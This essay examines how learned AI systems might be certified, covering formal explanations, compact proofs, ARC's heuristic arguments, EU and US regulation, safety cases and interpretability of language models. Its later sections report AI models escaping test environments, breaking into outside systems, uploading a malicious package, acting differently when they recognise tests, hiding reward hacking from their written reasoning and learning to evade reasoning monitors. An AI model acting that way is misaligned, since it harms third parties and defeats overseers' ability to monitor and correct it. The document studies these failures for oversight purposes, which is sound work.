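SHAP counts the missing guarantor against Anna, although having one could not have changed her result. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact SHAP-style values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest value.

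Both papers conclude that such values mislead people, which is a little harsh, since the values do correctly compare Anna with other applicants. But if Beth wants to know whether she can drop her guarantor, she needs the abductive explanation, which shows that she can as long as her debt stays low.

An abductive explanation can still hide discrimination. If the bank's rule used "is male" in place of "has a guarantor", the bank could truthfully tell a man with low debt that his income and debt were enough, and he would never learn that the rule favours men. An authority should therefore ask for all the explanations of a decision, or have a verifier check directly whether changing the applicant's sex can ever change the result.

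The guarantee also usually covers only the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that, for models that combine many decision trees, every case that matches the explanation gets the same classification. The model's confidence could still fall from 99% in one case to 51% in another.

### How large the models can be

A program can find an abductive explanation by releasing the features one at a time:

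1. Let one feature vary, and ask a verifier whether the output can change.
2. If it cannot, leave that feature free. If it can, hold the feature fixed from now on.
3. Go on to the next feature, and let it vary together with all the free ones.

The order in which the program tests features matters. In Beth's case, if it starts with debt, it will free that and then have to keep the guarantor. It can't test the two separately and then free both, because the bank would refuse her if she lost both.

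For an image, this takes about one verifier call per pixel. Early methods could explain only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 nodes that told two handwritten digits apart. They also let the free features take any value, which is rarely realistic for an image.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) instead limits how much each free pixel can change. Its explanations amount to robustness bounds in which some pixels stay fixed. For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, the average explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes to compute. Explanations for traffic signs took 14 minutes, even though the pixels could change by only 0.5%.

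The team compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that looks for parts of an image that are almost sufficient for the model's prediction. When they replaced the rest of the picture with pieces of 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits held every time. VeriX explanations hold for every change within their limits, but those limits allow much smaller changes than replacing the background, so the two methods were not tested under the same conditions.

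They also explained a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. The explanations included the centreline, as expected, but also an empty patch of tarmac at the bottom of the image. The network's estimate apparently depends on the absence of a line there, which people looking for its reasons might easily overlook.

Later work has reached larger networks, but with weaker explanations. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that tools can find explanations with no superfluous pixels only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time, and the program then has to keep pixels that may not matter.

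Their own method labels such pixels as undecided and lets them vary in later checks. They tried it on digit classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs. The explanations for three test images averaged 457 pixels, more than half the image. The verifier found a label change for 207 of those pixels and left 249 undecided. Each image took 74 minutes, compared with four hours for the standard method, which never found a label change.

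Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), a team from Airbus and the Hebrew University, had a similar experience with *FAME*, which frees many pixels at once by bounding their combined effect. On one traffic-sign network, it gave slightly smaller explanations than an improved version of VeriX, and took 7 seconds instead of 185. It also explained a small residual network, a type common in image recognition, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main search took about 32 minutes per photo, and the explanation still included more than half of the pixels.

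Explanations of this size are hard to read. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, allow explanations that relate features to one another, such as "income is at least three times the debt". They can explain deeper networks than earlier logic-based methods, but they say the explanations are still large and complex and need separate visualisation tools. A more readable alternative is to look for a minimal set of human concepts instead of pixels, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does.

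An authority could use a formal explanation to rule out a suspected shortcut in a particular case. If the word "portable" lies outside the explanation of a chest X-ray, no permitted change to those letters can alter the finding. A saliency map doesn't guarantee this, and an ordinary robustness bound doesn't distinguish the letters from the lung. But the guarantee wouldn't cover erasing the word, because replacing white letters with a dark background changes pixels by almost the full brightness range, far beyond the limits in these studies. It also wouldn't apply to any other X-ray.

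### Understanding that shortens a proof

Compact proofs cover a model's accuracy over all its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a task simple enough to prove everything about, which is naming the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 small single-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time.

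There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the accuracy by trying them all. This proof is long and requires no understanding.

The team then worked out how the models do the task. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each number, and in these models that amount grows about 3.4 times with each step up in value. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 40, the 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 40. The model then copies the number with the most attention.

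This understanding makes a shorter proof possible. The attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences made from the largest number, the last number and one other, which is about 64³ (262,144) combinations. Still shorter proofs treat all clearly smaller numbers alike, or replace parts of the network with simple approximations.

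| Proof | Computer operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat clearly smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst. A vague explanation therefore needs a long proof, and an inaccurate one supports only a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building the proof and found that shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the model. Proofs of the same length tended to establish higher accuracy for models that matched the explanation more closely. Proof length and proven accuracy can therefore be used together to grade an explanation, without relying on whether a person finds it convincing.

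The main obstacle is small errors that nobody can explain. Each part of the network differs slightly from its simple description. In practice these differences mostly cancel out, but we can't assume this in a proof. In one of the short proofs, a cruder way of bounding such errors lowered the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%. The errors could build up further in a network with more layers.

An authority that only needs to know average accuracy would do better with ordinary tests. Testing 10,000 random sequences at the models' average accuracy would support a claim of 98.4% accuracy with 99% confidence, by the formula for independent test cases, which is better than any of the short proofs. But a compact proof also confirms how the model works, which neither a test score nor a saliency map does, and it covers the whole input space, unlike a local robustness bound. It does require an exact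 description of the inputs and the right answers, which nobody has for chest X-rays.

Later studies have extended the method to slightly harder arithmetic. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines a network that adds numbers the way a clock does, so that 9 plus 5 is 2. It finds that part of the network approximates an integral, and uses this to seek bounds without running that part on every input. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main difficulty with larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand. It explores whether a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into features shared across layers, could supply the explanation instead.

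### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Gross and colleagues suggest that accepting an argument about what typically happens is one way to avoid the build-up of worst-case errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is trying to develop such arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call them heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The basic rule is to treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

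Suppose a network fails dangerously only when two internal signals are both wrong, and each is wrong once in 10,000 cases. If the errors are assumed to be independent, the estimated failure rate is one in 100 million. Someone then shows from the weights that glare disturbs both signals, and the estimate rises to, say, one in 20,000. Neither estimate requires observing a failure, whereas supporting the first by testing would take about 300 million cases without a failure.

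The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* shows how a heuristic argument differs from sampling, using the question of what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 1,000 of them are checked and 530 do, sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A heuristic argument starts from one half and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 50.000003%. The true share is very close to one half. ARC applies the same caution to AI models and never assumes that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its behaviour in tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would violate that assumption.

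Experiments on rare failures have so far favoured more conventional methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often small language models produce particular outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the output, then adjusts the estimate to account for oversampling those inputs. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates from it. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation, though it can miss failures that its search doesn't find.

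*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes another statistical method. The method retrains a copy of the model to misbehave more often, then uses the copy to estimate how often the original would misbehave on the same input. It doesn't need to start from an example of the failure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mostly on simpler networks. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design, some method of analysing the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. ARC has such a method for basic networks with random weights. The method passes summary statistics from layer to layer instead of individual inputs. ARC has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve ARC's algorithms for these networks.

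Trained networks are harder, because training creates structure that a random network lacks. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms and give it to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of why a model performs well in training might leave out a hidden plan to misbehave later, since the plan contributes nothing to that performance.

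Paul Christiano recently returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but puts the chance that people can find them with reasonable resources below 50%. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

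If it succeeds, an authority could get an estimate for failures as rare as one in a billion, which neither testing nor a saliency map can provide. A robustness bound can rule out some failures, but it doesn't give a rate for the rest. The estimate would still not be a proof, and it would lack the confidence level that comes with a random sample. It would also rest on a presumption of independence, which Butler and Finelli refused to accept for life-critical software. ARC answers that when the presumption fails, there is always an argument that would show why. An authority would need some way to know that nobody had missed that argument.

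## What makers of general-purpose models must show

EU and US laws make the largest developers of general-purpose models document their models, test them for dangerous abilities and report how they manage the risks, but neither the EU nor the United States requires an authority to certify a general-purpose model before release. The evidence is almost entirely documents and test results. Developers don't have to explain how a model reaches its outputs or prove that the outputs stay within any limit.

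### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires nearly every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

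Systemic risk means that a model is among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the makers of such models to do four more things:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
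- protect the model against theft and attack

Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 or in another way. In certification terms, the Code is a means of compliance. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a process that comes to roughly this:

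1. The company writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, including at least one that no model has reached yet. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the ways in which the model could cause large-scale harm and writes scenarios for them. It always has to consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
3. It tests the model with benchmarks, simulations and adversarial attacks. It may also study whether people perform a dangerous task better with the model than without it.
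4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or holds the model back.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on all this before release.

After release, the company has to keep watching for problems and report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. It also has to give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with few safety restrictions, unless equally safe models are available to them.

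None of these steps requires anyone to understand how the model works internally. The tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. The Code's safety margins are meant to allow for this. The company chooses the tiers, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and needs no permission to release the model.

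Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses what they commit each company to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments are the right thing to assess because new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies accountable. An outsider could easily check a promise to pause if the model completes half of a named set of hacking tasks, but can't check a promise to pause "if the risk becomes unacceptable".

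### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received one, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

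The questions became more urgent that summer after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

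Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. This is doubtful because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The main model in the OpenAI incident was a research model that the company did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the exemption applies, the EU has no clear power over a model that causes damage before it goes on sale.

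The Commission's model evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request, so the Commission will have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as TensorFeed reports. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

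New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian law and the EU rules. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight.

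### How a safety case works

A safety case explains why the evidence shows that a system is safe, which test reports alone do not do. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its main claim is that the release will not noticeably increase serious cyberattacks. With invented figures, the rest of the case might look like this:

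| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model refuses nearly all requests for serious help with an attack | Outside testers made 3,000 varied attempts and succeeded in 6 |
| The company stops people who keep trying | In drills, it closed every account within ten attempts |
| Nobody can run the model without its safeguards | An audit of the servers that store the weights |
| The company will notice if any of this changes | Weekly attack tests, and a rule for withdrawing the model |

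With the claims side by side, a reviewer can see how much each depends on the others. The testers succeeded in 0.2% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 500 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰), so refusals alone are not enough. If the company closes every account after ten attempts, an attacker has only a 2% chance of success per account and needs 50 accounts to make 500 attempts. The reviewer should then ask how hard it is to open 50 accounts, which none of the evidence addresses. This calculation also understates the risk, because an attacker who finds a request that works can share it with others.

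In the simplest safety case, a developer argues that its model is incapable of the dangerous act. That argument fails as models improve, and after the break-ins of 2026 the leading companies can hardly use it for hacking. They have to argue instead that their safeguards work, or that a model could do little damage even if it tried.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has written examples of both kinds of argument. In 2024 its researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses tasks that represent them, and uses the model's failure at those tasks as evidence.

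In 2025 the Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sketched a safety case for an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to steal data. A team playing the adversary makes the agent behave as harmfully as possible, and the company tests whether its controls stop the theft. The case can hold even if the agent has bad intentions, but only if the team finds attacks at least as good as the agent's own. The Institute has also sketched a safety case for an agent's honesty, based on training in which AI systems debate each other. Several steps of that argument depend on unsolved research problems.

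OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the autumn of 2026, argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases its "aspirational north star" but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour.

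OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's procedure in November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### When the developer writes its own case

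A developer that wants to release a model may look for evidence that it is safe without also looking for evidence that it is dangerous. Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. Engineers finished a safety case for it in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

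Defenders of safety cases rightly reply that the developer knows the system best, and that applicants prepare the evidence in every kind of certification. But certification also requires an examiner who can reject that evidence. An oil company in British waters writes its own safety case, and cannot operate the platform until the regulator accepts it. OpenAI, by contrast, can release a model without anyone outside the company accepting its safety case.

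OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The document also includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

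These assessors could expose a weak argument, but they have no legal power to stop a release. OpenAI also supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Such laws could give outside examiners a more formal role.

### From certifying a model to certifying a use

A product built on a general-purpose model usually has a complete list of intended functions, even though the model itself does not. An authority can therefore examine the product for its stated use, much as it would any other learned system. But the company selling the product often knows little about the model inside it.

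Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system, with all the duties that involves. Suppose a small firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, using a language model that it rents from a large developer. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm has to prepare the technical file:

| What the firm needs to know | How it can find out |
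|---|---|
| How accurate the rankings are for each group of applicants | Test the tool on real applications |
| Whether small changes alter the ranking | Reword the same CV and compare |
| Where the model's training data came from | Ask the developer |
| How the developer trained the model, and why in that way | Ask the developer |
| Whether the model will change | Agree on a fixed version |

The developer does have to help. Companies that signed the Code must normally supply documentation of the model's architecture, training method, data sources and measures against bias within 14 days of a request. Article 25 also requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. But a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk use of its own AI system need not hand over its documentation if someone else turns the system into a high-risk one.

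The firm's main question is whether the model ranks applicants with foreign names lower. Even complete documentation, including a description of the training data, would not answer it, but the firm can find out by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. If the local name ranks higher in 560 of 1,000 pairs and the foreign name in the rest, the model almost certainly favours local names, because a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 such tests. The firm can run this test without an explanation of the model or help from the developer.

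But the result applies only to the version the firm tested. If the developer later replaces the model, the technical file describes a system that no longer exists. A fixed version, or at least a warning before each change, may therefore help the firm more than a fuller account of the training. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for companies like this one to report problems.

### Language models in medicine and aviation

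The FDA reviews devices for a stated use, so a general chatbot sold without medical claims does not normally need its approval. A product that uses the same model to treat depression does.

The FDA has held two advisory meetings on generative AI, one in 2024 on how to regulate it and one in 2025 on mental health devices, including chatbots that work with or without a clinician's oversight. At the second, it asked its advisers to consider an imaginary chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression. It then widened the use, for example to a version sold without a prescription, and asked about the risks and the evidence needed. Both versions could use the same underlying model, but the one sold without a prescription would have no doctor to notice if a patient got worse.

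Michelle Tarver of the FDA said in April 2026 that the agency would share its initial thoughts on generative AI towards the end of the year, MedTech Dive reports. She also said developers have to train AI on data that reflect the intended patients, and should validate it on such patients. A company that rents a language model can validate it this way, but probably can't show whose data the model was trained on.

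Validation is much easier when the use is narrow. Nobody can define a perfect summary of a patient's file, but if a summarising product's stated use is to list every recorded drug allergy, the maker can count the allergies it misses. About 3,000 representative files without a missed allergy would support a claim that the product fails on fewer than one file in a thousand.

EASA's proposed Issue 03 would extend its aviation guidance to large language models but exclude artificial general intelligence, which the agency considers impossible to certify at present. According to mefby, applicants could use off-the-shelf language models only under strict criticality limits and after a careful evaluation of their performance. These applicants did not choose the training data and cannot document the learning process as EASA normally expects, so their evidence would have to come mostly from tests in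 the intended use.

In September 2026 EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that an AI tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An engineer could therefore use an unqualified language model to draft tests for flight software if the engineer reviews each one. A mechanic who follows a model's answer about a repair without checking it in the manual would need a qualified tool.

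The safety of the lighter treatment depends on how well engineers check the drafts, and an engineer who has just approved 200 good drafts may read the next one less carefully. An authority could ask the company to plant some faulty drafts among the real ones and count how many its engineers catch.

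## Whether explanations or guarantees scale to general-purpose models

Researchers can now interpret parts of the computation inside a large language model, but not enough of it to vouch for the rest. Proofs about how such a model behaves are less developed. The approach that has advanced most is proving that a model's output, such as a computer program, is correct, which is possible only when someone can state precisely what "correct" means.

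### Reading a language model's internals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers called activations for each one. A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to store many more concepts than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, then reconstructs x from f:

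f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given token. (The columns of V have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking f and enlarging V.) People then read the texts that activate a feature and name the feature.

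In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the team fixed this feature at a high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge, so the feature evidently influenced its output.

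Circuit tracing connects features into steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute and calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones on a single prompt. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

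### Use in release decisions

The system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 describes an early use of such methods to inform a release. Sonnet 4.5 had behaved much better than its predecessors in automated audits, in which another model generates situations that might provoke misbehaviour. But in about 13% of the transcripts its output mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

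Anthropic's researchers investigated in three steps:

1. They ran versions of the model from early and late in its later training on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had grown most between the two versions. Several of these concerned fake or suspicious content.
3. They suppressed the model's representations of being tested and ran the scenarios again, with random changes to the activations as a comparison.

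With the representation suppressed, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so part of its good conduct had depended on recognising the test. Test scores could not have revealed this dependence. But the experiment is an imperfect guide to real use, because suppressing a representation may disturb other things in the model. Anthropic still considered the model its best-aligned so far and released it.

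Later system cards made more use of these tools. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This distinguishes knowing violations from mistakes, and the two may need different fixes.

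An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed every audit transcript for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's recognition of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the model's card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A certifying authority would need that estimate, since if the model chose differently in 43% of the transcripts because it suspected a test, those transcripts are poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

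### How much remains unread

The features describe only part of the computation. In Templeton and colleagues' study, they left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The reconstruction evidently lost information the model uses, because performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much compute.

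Circuit tracing has similar gaps. The readable substitute matched the original model's next token about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens. Like a LIME explanation, each result describes the model's behavior on a single input.

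Sparse autoencoders have also given disappointing results on practical tasks. A team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Their baseline, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples), was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. Probes built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on those new kinds of request. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

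A probe needs labelled examples, however, so people can only use it to look for something they already suspect. In the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, the autoencoder revealed features that nobody had specified in advance, as the pneumonia model's graphs had revealed the asthma problem. Autoencoders are therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring risks, and an applicant would still have to confirm each hypothesis with an experiment.

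### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the ambitious case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He hoped that developers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei feared that very powerful models might arrive before then, and wanted companies and governments to speed up the research.

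In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed. Outside examiners under the EU AI Act usually start with the same limited access as the fourth team.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the methods make errors of unknown size and leave many small effects unexplained. Failing to find a deceptive plan would not show that none exists, although finding one would be strong evidence of deception. A capable model might also learn to represent its plans in ways the tools cannot detect. He still thought interpretability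 was worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, since tests of behaviour have serious weaknesses too. In December 2025 his team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems on which it could measure progress.

Events since then mostly support Nanda. Anthropic used interpretability in its assessment of Mythos 5, but has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of how badly the model could behave. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of real incidents, not a discovery inside the model. Amodei's target date is still a year away, so his hope has not yet failed.

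### Whether written reasoning reveals the real reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were faithful to how the model reached its answer, it would be the easiest explanation to use, since anyone can read it. Anthropic tested its faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

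The team also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings the exploit appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so someone relying on that reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating there.

Circuit tracing shows how a model's explanation can come to differ from its computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that description from human texts, and learned to do the calculation separately.

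Written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues this using tasks that required several steps of written work. OpenAI's researchers (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that looked bad, it learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning. A certification authority should therefore ask whether the developer has rewarded or penalised a model for how its reasoning looks.

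A serious failure of written reasoning came to light in 2026. In a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Throughout the exercise, it wrote that it was in a simulation. It registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

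In July, Anthropic concluded from these statements that the model had believed them, and described the episode as closer to an operational failure. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), after several experiments:

- Its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
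- They showed fresh copies of the model the individual results it had received. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
- They asked the model about possible harm. It admitted more when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

Readings of the model's activations pointed the same way, but only weakly. Anthropic attributes the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The model's written reasoning misled people, and it also led new monitors that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 record to wrongly classify the environment as simulated. An accident investigator should treat a model's written reasoning as a claim to check against the record, and changing the evidence, as Anthropic did, is a good way to check it.

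### Why robustness bounds do not carry over

Local robustness makes sense for images, where slightly brightening a pixel doesn't change what the image shows, but text has no equivalent. Adding the single word "not" to a request should change the answer completely. Two requests with no words in common can deserve the same answer. A model could therefore satisfy a bound on how much its output changes by ignoring differences that matter.

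Engineers would rather prove that a model never gives harmful answers, but there is no agreed definition of harm that a verifier could use. For example, a nurse who needs to know the lethal dose of a medicine may send the same request as a poisoner, so the text alone may not show whether answering would be harmful.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and current models accept far longer ones. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a proof cannot leave them out, because attackers have used strings of apparent gibberish to get past a model's refusals.

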